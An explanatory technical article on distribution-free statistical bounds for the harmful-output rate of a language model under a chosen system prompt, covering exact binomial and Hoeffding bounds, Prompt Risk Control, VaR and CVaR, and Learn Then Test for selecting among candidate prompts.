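# Distribution-free guarantees on harmful outputs for a chosen language model prompt

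## What a certified bound on a prompt's harm rate says

A distribution-free guarantee on harmful output is a statistical upper limit on how often, or how badly, a language model's replies go wrong under a particular set of instructions. The limit comes from a sample of scored replies and needs no theory of how the model works inside. "Distribution-free" means that the limit holds whatever the distribution of the data, provided the sample was drawn correctly.

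The operator of a language model is the company or person who deploys it. The operator writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives with every query a user sends. A bank's system prompt might tell the model to discuss only the bank's own products and to refuse tax advice. "Prompt" on its own will always mean the system prompt, not a user's query. Operators often have several wordings to choose from, and Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2024) observe in *Prompt Risk Control* that operators usually choose by average score on a set of test queries.

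A loss is a score for one reply, usually between 0 and 1, where higher is worse. It can be binary, with 1 for a reply that a judge (a model that scores or screens text) flags as harmful, or graded, like a toxicity score. Risk summarizes the losses over all the queries the deployed model will receive. The simplest summary is the average, which for a binary loss is the harm rate. Others depend on the highest losses. For example, Zollo and colleagues imagine an organization that wants at least 92.5% of its chatbot's replies to have a toxicity score below 0.05.

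To certify a prompt, the operator collects a calibration set, which is a sample of queries, each with the model's reply under that prompt and the reply's loss. The operator also fixes two numbers in advance, the target alpha, which is the highest risk the operator will accept, and the failure probability delta. A certificate is the statement that the prompt's risk is at most alpha, made by a procedure whose chance of being wrong, over the draw of the calibration set, is at most delta.

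### Why a good average is not a bound

If 1% of queries under a prompt lead to a harmful reply, an operator who tests the prompt on 100 queries will see no harm with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. The measured average is then zero, which does not distinguish this prompt from a much safer one.

Public test suites have the same weakness at lower harm rates. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how often a model with a known harm rate would pass such a suite without a single harmful reply. On AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, a model with a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 would pass 59.4% of the time, and a model with a rate of 1 in 10,000 would pass 94.9% of the time.

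An average also doesn't show how the losses are distributed. Zollo and colleagues point out that the prompt with the most helpful replies on the test queries may produce very toxic replies for some users.

### The exact bound for a yes-or-no harm score

Let p be the unknown harm rate under a given prompt and K the number of harmful replies among n. If the queries are independent draws from the same traffic, K follows the binomial distribution:

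P(K = j) = C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j)

Here C(n, j) counts the ways of picking j replies out of n. Now suppose the operator has observed k harmful replies. A high value of p makes so low a count improbable. Raise p, therefore, until the chance of seeing k or fewer harmful replies has fallen to exactly delta, and call that value U:

P(K ≤ k, if the harm rate were U) = delta

U is the one-sided Clopper-Pearson upper confidence bound, which dates from 1934. For any fixed true rate p, U falls below p only if the observed count is so low that, at rate p, a count that low or lower has probability less than delta. The probability of observing such a count is therefore less than delta. This argument does not depend on the model or the kind of harm.

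With no harmful replies the equation has a closed solution. The chance of a clean sheet at rate U is (1 − U)^n, so

U = 1 − delta^(1/n)

For 300 clean replies and a delta of 0.05, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1.0%. One harmful reply among the 300 raises it to about 1.6%. Three raise it to about 2.6%, although only 1.0% of the 300 replies are harmful.

When none of the n sampled outputs is harmful, the bound is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. This is known as the rule of three. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, cites it for the number of samples needed to accept AI-made engineering work on statistical grounds. Some papers report a slightly larger upper bound from the same data because they also compute a lower one. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, split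 the failure probability between the upper and lower bounds, which would turn the 1.0% above into 1.2%.

The formula can also be solved for the number of clean replies an operator needs. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) derives 2,995 as the smallest sample that brings the bound below one in 1,000 at 95% confidence. Kaur gets the same number and also gives sample sizes for looser and tighter bounds. The last column below uses the simple Hoeffding bound, a cruder formula for graded losses that is discussed later.

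| Harm rate to rule out | Clean replies needed, exact bound | Clean replies needed, simple Hoeffding bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | about 15,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 1.5 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 150 million |

The 30,000 replies in the last row are enough only if none of them is harmful. If the true rate were one in 20,000, half the target, 30,000 queries would still produce at least one harmful reply about 78% of the time, and the certificate would fail. With one harmful reply, the operator would need about 47,000 replies. In practice, an operator can certify a rate of one in 10,000 only for a prompt whose true rate is well below that.

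Existing test suites are far below these sizes. The largest of the eight that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 items, and a run with no harmful outputs on it supports a bound of 0.14%, or one in 701. That is useful for common harms, but almost no help in ruling out a rate of one in 100,000, which would be catastrophic for some harms.

Ranking two prompts by harm rate takes more queries than bounding each rate. Kaur calculates that it takes about 3,679 queries per model to detect, with 80% power, the difference between harm rates of 1% and 0.5%, and the same arithmetic applies to two prompts on one model. An operator with 300 clean replies under each of two prompts can bound both harm rates at about 1% and still not know which prompt is safer.

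### Graded losses and the Hoeffding bound

The binomial formula does not fit a judge that returns a toxicity score of, say, 0.37. The standard tool for such losses is Hoeffding's inequality, which needs only that every loss lies between 0 and 1. Write R for the true average loss and r for the average on the calibration set. The chance that r falls short of R by x or more is at most exp(−2nx²). Set that expression equal to delta, solve for x, and the result is an upper confidence bound:

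U = r + √( ln(1/delta) / (2n) )

With 300 replies and a delta of 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality adds a margin of 7.1 percentage points. An operator whose 300 replies were all harmless would have to report 7.1%, whereas the exact bound is 1.0%. The margin depends only on n and delta, so it is the same whether the losses are all zero or spread over the whole range. Hoeffding's bound is therefore loosest when harm is rare, as it usually is for a deployed prompt. Near a rate of one half, the two bounds are close. For 150 harmful replies in 300, Hoeffding's bound is 57% and the exact bound is about 55%.

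There is no reason to accept this looser bound for yes-or-no losses. In *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021) present the simple Hoeffding formula for illustration only, and write that for such losses the exact binomial result "should always be used". They also give a tighter form of Hoeffding's inequality for graded losses. When every loss in the sample is zero, this form reduces to the clean-sheet equation above, (1 − U)^n = delta, so the 7.1% results from the simplified formula, not from using graded scores.

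Other bounds use the spread of the observed losses. The empirical Bernstein bound replaces the fixed margin with one that shrinks with the sample variance, plus a small correction. For 300 zero losses it gives about 2.9%. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) compares the Hoeffding and Bernstein bounds on ordinary errors, not harm, in tasks such as name extraction and question answering. At strict targets, switching from Hoeffding to Bernstein raised the number of certified configurations from 51 to 72. At looser targets Hoeffding certified more, because the Bernstein correction outweighed the reduction in the margin. For graded losses in general, Bates and colleagues recommend a more elaborate variance-adaptive bound by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, which did best in their simulations.

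### What the calibration queries have to be like

All of these bounds depend on how the operator drew the queries. They usually require the queries to be independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each query comes from the same distribution and none influences another. An operator with a log of a million past queries can meet this requirement by using a random number generator to pick 300 entries, returning each to the log before the next pick.

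Exchangeability is a weaker condition than i.i.d. sampling. Data are exchangeable if shuffling their order leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Suppose the log holds only 500 queries, five of them about weapons, and the operator shuffles it and draws from the top without replacement. After one weapons query, the chance that the next is also about weapons drops from 5 in 500 to 4 in 499, so the draws are not independent. They are still exchangeable, because every order of the log is equally likely. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in their textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, treat exchangeability as the basic requirement of conformal prediction, the family of methods from which much of this work descends, and i.i.d. data as a sufficient but stronger condition.

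Both conditions fail if the operator calibrates on queries its staff wrote before launch and then opens the service to the public. A query's position in the sequence then reveals whether it came from staff or the public, and shuffling the queries would destroy that pattern. Calibrating on a public test suite causes a similar problem. Kaur compared two popular suites of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries and found that the suites' items were about three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The comparison covers only ordinary use. How closely the suites resemble real attacks is an open question because there is no large public record of attacks.

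Independence can also fail in a way that is harder to notice, when a test set contains many paraphrases of a few templates. If the model handles one paraphrase well, it probably handles the others from the same template well too, so the number of queries, n, overstates the evidence. The usual correction divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of paraphrases per template and ρ is the correlation within a template. With 25 paraphrases per template and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, and 300 queries carry about as much information as 88 independent ones. Kaur advises against putting the reduced number into the Clopper-Pearson formula, which assumes a whole number of independent trials, and recommends modeling the dependence instead.

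The sample size, too, has to be fixed beforehand. Suppose an operator's prompt has a true harm rate of 1%, and the operator runs fresh audits of 300 queries until one finds no harmful outputs. Each audit has about a 5% chance of finding none, but the chance that at least one of 20 audits does so is 63%. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* notes that an audit whose stopping point depends on its results needs a sequential procedure instead.

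### The prompt is a setting, not a draw

A certificate requires the queries in the calibration set to be exchangeable with those that arrive later, all answered under the same prompt. It does not require operators to write the prompt at random. As Zollo and colleagues put it, the randomness in a certificate comes from the draw of the calibration set. The prompt stays fixed throughout, so its harm rate can be bounded however the operator chose it.

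Deliberate writing does affect the guarantee if the operator looks at the calibration losses while choosing the wording. When a prompt is selected because it did well on those 300 queries, part of its score is due to luck, so the operator needs to correct the bound for the number of prompts tried or compute it on a fresh sample.

The certificate also depends on the model version and the sampling temperature, which controls how much the model varies its word choice. Changing either one changes the distribution of replies, so the old certificate no longer applies. In a small example, Nazeri and colleagues sampled many replies to one fixed input and found no harmful ones at a temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0. For a model behind a company's interface, Zollo and colleagues therefore add the condition that nobody modifies it without the operator's knowledge.

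The same experiment has a second source of randomness, because a language model can answer one query differently each time. Nazeri and colleagues bound the harm rate over this variation alone. Sampling 300 replies to one query gives a bound for that query only. Sampling one reply to each of 300 randomly drawn queries bounds the rate across the traffic, which is the rate required for a deployment certificate and already averages over the model's own variation.

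Published figures sometimes mix the share of inputs that draw a harmful response with the share of responses that are harmful. Anthropic reported that four of 328 test inputs drew a response from Claude 2 that was judged more harmful than a reference refusal. Kaur notes that the testers sampled five responses per input, 1,640 in all. Four such inputs out of 328 give an interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of inputs that draw a harmful response. The published numbers are not enough to calculate the share of harmful responses, which is closer to what users experience.

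### Two kinds of promise

The discussion so far has concerned a high-probability bound on the risk, P(R ≤ alpha) ≥ 1 − delta, where the probability is over calibration sets. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) aims for a bound of this form, as do Bates and colleagues. An operator who gets a certificate has a bound on the deployed prompt's long-run risk, with a chance of at most delta that an unlucky calibration set has made it false.

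Other work bounds the expected loss on the next case, E[L] ≤ alpha, with no delta. The expectation averages over both the next query and the calibration set, so a lucky calibration set can offset an unlucky one. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) proves such a bound for a method that sets a single threshold, assuming only exchangeability.

Neither guarantee implies the other at the same alpha. Suppose a procedure leaves half of all operators with a harm rate of 0.1% and the other half with 1.9%. The expected loss is 1.0%, so an expected-loss guarantee at 1% holds, even though half of the operators run a system with a harm rate above 1%. Conversely, a high-probability bound at 1% with a delta of 0.05 does not limit the harm rate in the remaining 5% of calibrations. If the harm rate there were 100%, the expected loss could reach almost 6%.

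One experiment in *Conformal Risk Control* shows this spread, though it measured missed pixels in medical images of polyps rather than harmful replies. With a target of 10% and 1,000 calibration images, the average loss over 1,000 random splits of the data was 9.87%, as the theory requires. The standard deviation was 1.14 percentage points, so if the results were roughly bell-shaped, more than four in ten splits had a loss above 10%. Some of that scatter comes from measuring on only 781 test images. The difference between the two guarantees still matters in practice to an operator with one calibration set and one deployment.

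Checking for a delta is a safer way to tell which guarantee a paper gives than going by the name, because papers use the names inconsistently. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) uses "conformal risk control" for the guarantee on expected loss and "risk-controlling prediction sets" for the high-probability version. But Kotte uses "conformal risk control" for a guarantee with a delta, and so does *IntroConformal* (2026), a paper on factual errors in models that describe images, which uses a Hoeffding bound inside the Learn Then Test procedure.

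The high-probability kind of guarantee is usually the right one for prompts. Conformal risk control, in the strict sense, requires settings that can be ordered so that the loss never rises as the setting becomes more cautious. A filter's threshold can meet this condition, but five wordings of a system prompt have no order from least to most cautious along which every reply improves. The condition matters because Angelopoulos and colleagues construct losses without this order for which their method's expected loss comes arbitrarily close to the worst possible value. Learn Then Test does not require an order, because it tests each setting separately for excess risk and corrects for the number of tests. *CARE* (2026), a system that checks medical summaries for errors, uses conformal risk control for its one ordered threshold against invented content and Learn Then Test for a two-dimensional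 grid of settings against omissions.

### What the bound leaves open

Delta describes the procedure, so a certificate at 95% confidence does not mean that this prompt has a 95% chance of being safe. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* states that its own audit bound is a guarantee about repeated audits, and that it gives neither a probability for the rate itself nor a forecast of zero errors. At a certified rate of one in 10,000, a service that answers a million queries a day may still produce 100 harmful replies daily.

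A bound on the average harm rate does not limit the rate for any individual user. An average of 1% could mean 1% for everyone, or 50% for the 2% of users who write about self-harm, or in a language the model handles badly, and zero for everyone else. An operator who cares about such a group has to define it in advance and certify its harm rate on a separate sample from that group, at the sample sizes given above, or choose a risk measure based on the worst replies instead of the average.

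Finally, the bound applies to the loss that the judge assigns. Nazeri and colleagues treat the judge as a black box, so the mathematics is the same whether it is a word list, a trained classifier or a human moderator. The certified number still depends on the judge, because a stricter judge flags more replies and so, as Kaur stresses, measures a higher harm rate in the same model. The bound does not cover harms that the judge does not score. A courteous reply that recommends ten times the safe dose of a drug may get a toxicity score near zero, so a prompt certified for toxicity could regularly produce such replies without violating its certificate.

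## Prompt Risk Control: choosing among twenty chatbot prompts

The formulas above bound the risk of one finished prompt. More often, an operator has several drafts and wants the most useful one that is safe enough. Prompt Risk Control, which Zollo and colleagues posted in 2023 and published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2024, is a method for making that choice. To their knowledge, nobody had applied distribution-free bounds to prompts before.

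### From candidate prompts to a certified set

The operator starts with a set of candidate prompts, a calibration set of queries, a loss, a risk measure, and values for alpha and delta. The method then has four steps:

1. Run every query through the model under every candidate prompt, and score each reply.
2. From the losses under each prompt, compute an upper confidence bound on that prompt's risk.
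3. Keep the prompts whose bound is below alpha.
4. Among the prompts that remain, deploy the one with the best average on some second score, such as helpfulness.

A candidate prompt can combine an instruction with a sample exchange. Zollo and colleagues imagine an organization with five of each, which gives 25 candidates.

The guarantee covers all the kept prompts together. Write S for the kept set and R(p) for the true risk of prompt p:

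P(R(p) ≤ alpha for every p in S) ≥ 1 − delta

To obtain this guarantee, the operator computes each prompt's bound using a failure probability of delta divided by the number of candidates. For 20 prompts and a delta of 0.05, that is 0.0025 per prompt. The operator can test all the prompts on the same queries, because this correction is valid however closely the results under different prompts are related.

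Generating replies takes most of the compute. Running each of the twenty prompts on 3,500 queries produces 70,000 replies, while the statistics run on an ordinary computer.

### Why the same data can serve both steps

Choosing the most helpful prompt on the same queries that certified it may look like a mistake, since selection by score partly rewards luck.

Prompt Risk Control avoids this problem because its guarantee covers every prompt the operator could choose. With probability at least 1 − delta, all the prompts in the kept set have a true risk of at most alpha. That bound therefore holds for whichever prompt the operator picks, even if the choice is based on scores from the calibration queries. The argument comes from the Learn Then Test method of Angelopoulos and colleagues, who write that the user can choose "without concern about double-dipping".

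The argument applies only to the risk bound. The chosen prompt's average helpfulness is the highest of several noisy averages, so it probably overstates how helpful the prompt will be in deployment. An operator who wants to publish that figure should measure it again on new queries.

### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

Let F(x) be the share of replies, over all future queries, with a loss of at most x. The quantile function Q(β) gives the smallest loss x for which F(x) is at least β, which is also called the value at risk (VaR) at level β. At β = 0.925, the VaR is the loss that 92.5% of replies do not exceed.

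The conditional value at risk (CVaR) averages the losses beyond that point:

CVaR(β) = 1/(1 − β) × ∫ Q(u) du, for u from β to 1

At β = 0.925, CVaR is the average loss among the worst 7.5% of replies. Suppose 92.5% of replies under each of two prompts have a toxicity of 0.04, and the rest score 0.10 under the first prompt and 0.95 under the second. VaR is 0.04 for both prompts, but CVaR is 0.10 for the first and 0.95 for the second. For this reason, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* that quantile targets often understate tail risk and that CVaR suits harms like toxicity better.

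VaR, CVaR and the plain average are all weighted averages of the quantile function, ∫ ψ(u) Q(u) du, with nonnegative weights ψ that integrate to one. The plain average weights every quantile level u equally, VaR puts all the weight on one level, and CVaR spreads it evenly over the worst levels.

*Quantile Risk Control* (Snell, Zollo and colleagues, 2022) uses this common form to bound all of these measures at once. If a curve B lies above Q at every level, replacing Q with B in the integral can only raise the result. So if the operator can use the calibration set to compute a curve that lies above Q with probability 1 − delta, that curve gives valid bounds on the average, and on VaR and CVaR at every level, with no further correction. Each additional prompt or loss still requires a correction, because it has its own quantile function.

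### Building the curve

To build the curve, the operator sorts the n calibration losses from the smallest, X(1), to the largest, X(n). The share of future replies that are no worse than the i-th smallest loss is F(X(i)). Nobody knows this share, but its distribution is the same for every model and every loss, provided no two losses are equal. It behaves like the i-th smallest of n random numbers between 0 and 1. (Ties only make the bound more cautious.)

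The operator can therefore calculate numbers b(1) to b(n) such that, with probability 1 − delta, F(X(i)) is at least b(i) for every i simultaneously. When these bounds hold, Q is at most X(i) at every level up to b(i). Above b(n), the sample doesn't limit Q, so the upper bound is the maximum loss, 1.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov and Berk-Jones methods differ in how they set these numbers. Kolmogorov-Smirnov subtracts the same margin everywhere. To a close approximation,

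b(i) = i/n − √( ln(1/delta) / (2n) )

This is the margin from the simple Hoeffding bound. With 3,500 replies and a delta of 0.05, it is 2.1 percentage points.

But the uncertainty is much smaller at the ends of the sample than in the middle. With 3,500 replies, the share of future replies below the sample median has a standard deviation of about 0.8 percentage points, compared with about 0.03 for the share below the sample maximum. Berk-Jones therefore sets each b(i) so that every F(X(i)) has the same small chance of falling below its b(i).

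The choice between the Kolmogorov-Smirnov and Berk-Jones curves matters for tail risk. If all 3,500 replies had a loss of zero, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov curve would still assign the maximum loss to the top 2.1% of levels, which gives a bound of 0.28 on CVaR at 92.5%. The Berk-Jones curve would assign it to only about the top 0.2%, which gives a bound of about 0.03.

Snell and colleagues compared the methods on a task where a model labels the objects in photographs, so the losses measure labeling errors, not harm. The table gives the average bound for three risk measures, along with the loss they measured on test images. The Waudby-Smith and Ramdas bound is tightest for the average loss, a bound built for a single quantile is tightest for VaR, and a version of Berk-Jones that ignores the low losses is tightest for CVaR.

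| Risk measure | Kolmogorov-Smirnov | Berk-Jones | Tightest method tested | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.142 | 0.088 | 0.055 | 0.048 |
| VaR | 0.287 | 0.179 | 0.166 | 0.13 to 0.15 |
| CVaR | 0.971 | 0.453 | 0.419 | 0.21 to 0.23 |

Even the best CVaR bound is about twice the measured value. Chen and colleagues explain part of this gap: a curve for the whole quantile function is valid for every possible weighting at once, but the operator usually needs only one, so the actual failure probability is well below delta. In exchange, the operator can change the risk measure afterwards. If a regulator asks for the 95% quantile instead of the 92.5% quantile, the operator can read a bound on it from the same curve.

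Chen and colleagues get tighter bounds by using a normal approximation for the one measure the operator cares about. In their tests on the toxicity of replies from Llama 2 7B, the risk came closer to the target than with either kind of curve. However, the guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples. Shi, Xi and colleagues (2026) tested this method on CVaR in *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control*, using 200 calibration examples from each of three datasets. The method kept the risk below the limit in about 84% of runs, less than the required confidence level.

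Shi and colleagues propose a bound that is tighter than the curves and valid for small samples. The n calibration losses divide the range of possible losses into n + 1 bins, and every way of distributing the next m losses among these bins is equally likely. With two calibration losses and one future loss, for example, the future loss has a one-third chance of falling in each of the three bins. The method moves each future loss to the top of its bin, calculates the risk for each distribution, and returns a value that the risk exceeds in at most a fraction delta of these distributions. In tests on image labeling, tumor images and emotion recognition, it reduced the average gap between the target and the achieved risk by up to 78.64%.

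This bound covers the next m cases, not the long run. Shi and colleagues assume i.i.d. losses, but the counting argument requires only exchangeability, meaning that all orderings of the losses are equally likely. They also select a setting from an ordered scale along which the loss never rises, and prompts have no such scale. The bound for one fixed setting does not depend on the scale, so an operator could in principle compute it for each prompt and correct for the number of candidates. Shi and colleagues' experiments do not include prompts.

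### The chatbot experiment

In the main experiment, Zollo and colleagues imagined an organization that wants a helpful chatbot whose replies are rarely toxic. They used Flan-T5-XXL, an open model with 11.3 billion parameters, and took queries from Anthropic's Helpfulness and Harmlessness dataset, which developers commonly use to train chatbots. A classifier called Detoxify scored each reply on six qualities, such as threats and insults, and the highest score was the loss. A separate reward model rated helpfulness.

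Prompt Risk Control chose among 20 candidate prompts using 3,500 calibration queries. The target was a value at risk (VaR) of at most 0.05 at the 92.5% level, with a delta of 0.05. The bounds came from the Berk-Jones curve.

The prompt with the highest average reward had toxicity above the 0.05 limit at the 92.5% quantile, measured on test queries that played no part in the choice. The most helpful prompt in the kept set stayed below the limit on the same queries.

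Zollo and colleagues print the reply at the 92.5% quantile for each prompt. Under the prompt with the best reward, a user asked how to sabotage a roller coaster and kill everyone on it, and the model suggested putting a bomb in it. Under the selected prompt, the reply at that quantile is a harmless definition of a honky-tonk. The model refused to answer the roller coaster question under the selected prompt. These single replies, chosen by rank, illustrate the result but add little evidence to the measured quantiles.

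The two prompts are similar, and both begin "You are a helpful chatbot." The prompt with the best reward tells the model to provide accurate information, share wisdom and be friendly, while the selected prompt tells it to spread positivity, share knowledge and be kind. Neither mentions toxic language or dangerous requests. Measuring the risk of each prompt is useful because it would be hard to guess from the wording which one would break the limit.

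The appendix lists 50 such prompts, but the comparison used 20. Correcting for 20 candidates is enough if the calibration losses were not used to narrow the list. If they were, the correction should cover all 50.

The i.i.d. requirement applies to the queries, not the prompts. The experiment met it by drawing the calibration and test queries at random from one dataset. An operator has to make the calibration queries match live traffic, which is much harder. In a separate experiment, Zollo and colleagues moved from ordinary to hostile queries.

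Flan-T5-XXL dates from 2022 and is far weaker than the chatbots that companies deploy now. The method needs only the model's replies, so it also works for a current model, but the toxicity rates and the ranking of the prompts do not apply to one. A current model that refuses most dangerous requests might well meet this limit under all 20 prompts. Its operator would then want to certify limits on rarer harms, which would require the larger samples described earlier.

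### What a limit at the 92.5% quantile permits

The VaR limit in this experiment, which requires the 92.5% quantile of toxicity to be at most 0.05, is equivalent to requiring that no more than 7.5% of replies score above 0.05. An operator who cares about only this limit can therefore count the replies above 0.05 and use the exact binomial bound.

For a single prompt and 3,500 queries, the exact bound certifies the limit if at most 236 replies, or 6.7%, score above 0.05. The Berk-Jones curve requires about 6.1% or less, and Kolmogorov-Smirnov 5.4%. Correcting for 20 candidates lowers the exact bound's maximum to 219 replies, or 6.3%.

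The certificate allows up to 7.5% of replies to be arbitrarily toxic, or up to 75,000 replies a day on a service with a million daily queries. It also does not identify which users receive them, as Zollo and colleagues point out in the conference version.

A CVaR limit of 0.05 at the same level would be much stricter. The worst 7.5% of replies would need an average toxicity of at most 0.05, so at most 0.375% of all replies could have the maximum score of 1. This limit would also be hard to certify with 3,500 queries. Even if every sampled reply had a loss of zero, the Berk-Jones bound for a single prompt would be about 0.03, so a prompt could meet the limit only if its sample contained very little toxicity.

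The operator could instead choose a higher quantile. With 3,500 queries and one prompt, the exact method can give a useful bound only up to about the 99.9% level, which still leaves one reply in a thousand without a limit.

These results all concern toxicity as measured by Detoxify's score, which is computed from the reply alone, without the query. In one example from the appendix, a user asks how to poison a large water supply, and the model politely offers to help and asks what kind of poisoning the user has in mind. That reply contains no insult or threat when read on its own.

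### Code generation: a bound on the average error

The other two i.i.d. experiments measure ordinary errors rather than harm. In the first, Zollo and colleagues bounded the failure rate of one fixed prompt for CodeLlama-7b on MBPP, a set of basic Python programming tasks. The model wrote ten programs per task, and the loss was 0 if at least one passed all the task's tests and 1 otherwise.

Prompt Risk Control compares two bounds on the average loss, the simple Hoeffding bound and the Hoeffding-Bentkus bound, over 100 trials, each with 500 randomly chosen tasks and a delta of 0.05. The Hoeffding-Bentkus bound, introduced by Bates and colleagues, takes the smaller of two results, one from a tighter form of Hoeffding's inequality and one from an inequality based on the binomial distribution. It was closer than the simple Hoeffding bound to the error rate on the remaining tasks, both with and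 without worked examples in the prompt.

Hoeffding-Bentkus improves modestly on the simple Hoeffding bound at this sample size. If 100 of 500 tasks failed, the simple Hoeffding bound would be 25.5% and Hoeffding-Bentkus about 24.0%. Since the loss is yes-or-no, the exact binomial bound applies here too, and would be about 23.2%.

The experiment is most useful for showing that a bound can take little extra work. An operator who has already scored a prompt on a random sample of tasks can compute the bound from the same scores.

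### Medical summaries: a bound on inequality

The second of these experiments limits how unevenly losses fall across users. Its measure is the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. If X and X′ are the losses of two independently drawn replies, then

G = E|X − X′| / (2 × E[X])

The coefficient is 0 when every reply has the same loss, and it approaches 1 when a few replies account for nearly all the loss. An operator can compute it without knowing users' age, sex or ethnicity.

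Bounding it requires a second curve. The average loss is in the denominator, so a lower average raises the coefficient, and an upper bound on losses is not enough. Deng, Zollo and colleagues (2023), in *Distribution-Free Statistical Dispersion Control for Societal Applications*, therefore use an upper curve B and a lower curve A for the quantile function:

G ≤ ∫ 2u B(u) du / ∫ A(u) du − 1

The lower curve comes from applying the numbers b(1) to b(n) from the other end of the sorted sample. Each curve alone fails with probability at most delta, but the two can fail on different samples. An operator who needs both to hold at once with probability at least 1 − delta can compute each at half of delta.

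Zollo and colleagues used this bound to choose a prompt for the open model Falcon 40B Instruct to shorten patients' medical questions for doctors. Each candidate combined one of nine instructions with up to three worked examples. The loss was one minus ROUGE-L, a score for how closely a summary's wording matches a human-written one. They used 500 calibration questions and required the losses to have a Gini coefficient of at most 0.33. The best prompt within this limit had a lower average ROUGE-L than the best prompt overall, but its losses were less unequal.

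Part of this trade-off comes from how the Gini coefficient is calculated. If a prompt made every summary worse by the same amount, the average loss would rise while the differences between losses stayed the same, so the Gini coefficient would fall.

For harm, the Gini coefficient can be badly misleading on its own. When the loss is yes-or-no and the harm rate is p, the coefficient equals 1 − p. A prompt with 1% harmful replies has a coefficient of 0.99, and one with 90% has a coefficient of 0.10, so a limit of 0.33 would reject the first and accept the second. An operator who wants to limit inequality of harm should combine the Gini limit with a limit on the average or the tail.

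If the operator knows which groups matter, a direct comparison between them is easier to interpret. Deng and colleagues compute upper and lower bounds on a measure such as the median loss for each group, then take the largest difference between groups that these bounds allow.

### When no prompt qualifies

Sometimes no candidate has a bound below alpha, so the kept set is empty. The guarantee then holds but is useless, because it covers no prompt. Angelopoulos and colleagues treat this as a normal outcome in which the method recommends no setting.

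Zollo and colleagues report two experiments in which the bounds gave little information. They asked Llama 2 7B to summarize news articles from two standard datasets, CNN/Daily Mail and XSum. The ROUGE-L scores were only about 0.15 to 0.20, so the losses were about 0.80 to 0.85. The bounds, particularly those on the tail, were close to the maximum of 1. A better statistical method would not have helped much, because any valid bound on the average loss must exceed the true average, which was very high.

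An empty set can also result from too small a sample. Suppose that 7.0% of replies under one chatbot prompt score above 0.05, which meets the limit of 7.5%. With 3,500 queries and the exact bound, that prompt would still pass only about 29% of the time if tested alone, and about 5% of the time as one of 20 candidates. An operator should therefore compare the measured risk with alpha before concluding that the model is at fault. If the measured risk is clearly below alpha, a larger sample may be enough for the prompt to pass.

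If the measured risk is above alpha, the operator can improve the model, as Zollo and colleagues suggest, or accept a higher risk. Raising alpha after seeing the results does not invalidate the bounds, because they hold for all the candidates simultaneously, whatever alpha is. But the operator then bases the limit on what the model can achieve rather than what users can tolerate. Many operators would rather rewrite the prompts and try again, which requires either new calibration queries or a correction that also counts the new prompts.

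## Certifying prompts written by an optimizer

Programs called prompt optimizers now do much of the rewriting of prompts. In these programs, a language model drafts a prompt, scores it on examples, and uses the errors to draft another. Like any deliberate choice of wording, the optimizer's choice affects the certificate only if it is based on the calibration losses.

### Twenty bounds fail more often than one

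A bound at 95% confidence fails for 5% of calibration sets. If an operator computes a bound for each of 20 prompts and the failures are independent, the chance that at least one bound fails is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Operators usually run all their prompts on the same queries, so the failures are not independent and the chance may be lower. An operator who doesn't know how the failures overlap has to assume the worst case, which is 20 × 5%, or 100%.

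The operator is also likely to pick a prompt whose bound is below its true rate of harmful replies, because a sample with unusually few harmful replies both makes the prompt look safe and lowers its bound.

Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees*, measured this effect on ordinary errors, not harm. They chose among 12 settings of a clothing-image classifier, with a target error rate of 20%. Picking the setting with the fewest calibration errors led to an error rate above the target in 53% of runs, compared with 3% for Learn Then Test. The gap depends on the amount of data. In the one run printed in full, with 10,000 calibration images, both methods picked the same setting.

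### Learn Then Test in detail

For each candidate prompt, Learn Then Test starts from the hypothesis that the prompt is unsafe, meaning that its risk is above alpha. It then computes a p-value, which measures how surprising the observed losses would be if that hypothesis were true. For k harmful replies among n, the exact version is

p-value = P(K ≤ k, if the harm rate were alpha)

The method certifies a single prompt if its p-value is at most delta. This is equivalent to requiring that the Clopper-Pearson upper bound U be at most alpha. If all 300 replies are clean and the target alpha is 1%, the p-value is 0.99^300, or about 0.049, so the prompt just passes at a delta of 0.05.

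With N prompts, a prompt's p-value must be at most delta/N for it to pass. This is the Bonferroni correction, which Prompt Risk Control also uses. At most N prompts are unsafe, and each of those passes with probability at most delta/N, so the chance that any unsafe prompt passes is at most delta.

For 20 prompts and a delta of 0.05, 300 harmless replies certify a harm rate of at most about 2.0%, twice the figure for a single prompt. To certify 1%, the operator needs 597 harmless replies instead of 299. The requirement grows slowly with the number of prompts, so 1,000 candidates would need only 986 harmless replies each.

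An operator with a good idea of which prompts are safest can avoid the correction. In fixed sequence testing, which Angelopoulos and colleagues recommend for many problems, the operator orders the prompts before looking at the calibration data, tests each one at the full delta, and stops at the first failure. An unsafe prompt can be certified only if the first unsafe prompt in the sequence passes, and the chance of that is at most delta. The operator can choose the order using scores on separate data. The guarantee holds even if the order is bad, but the operator certifies nothing if the first prompt fails.

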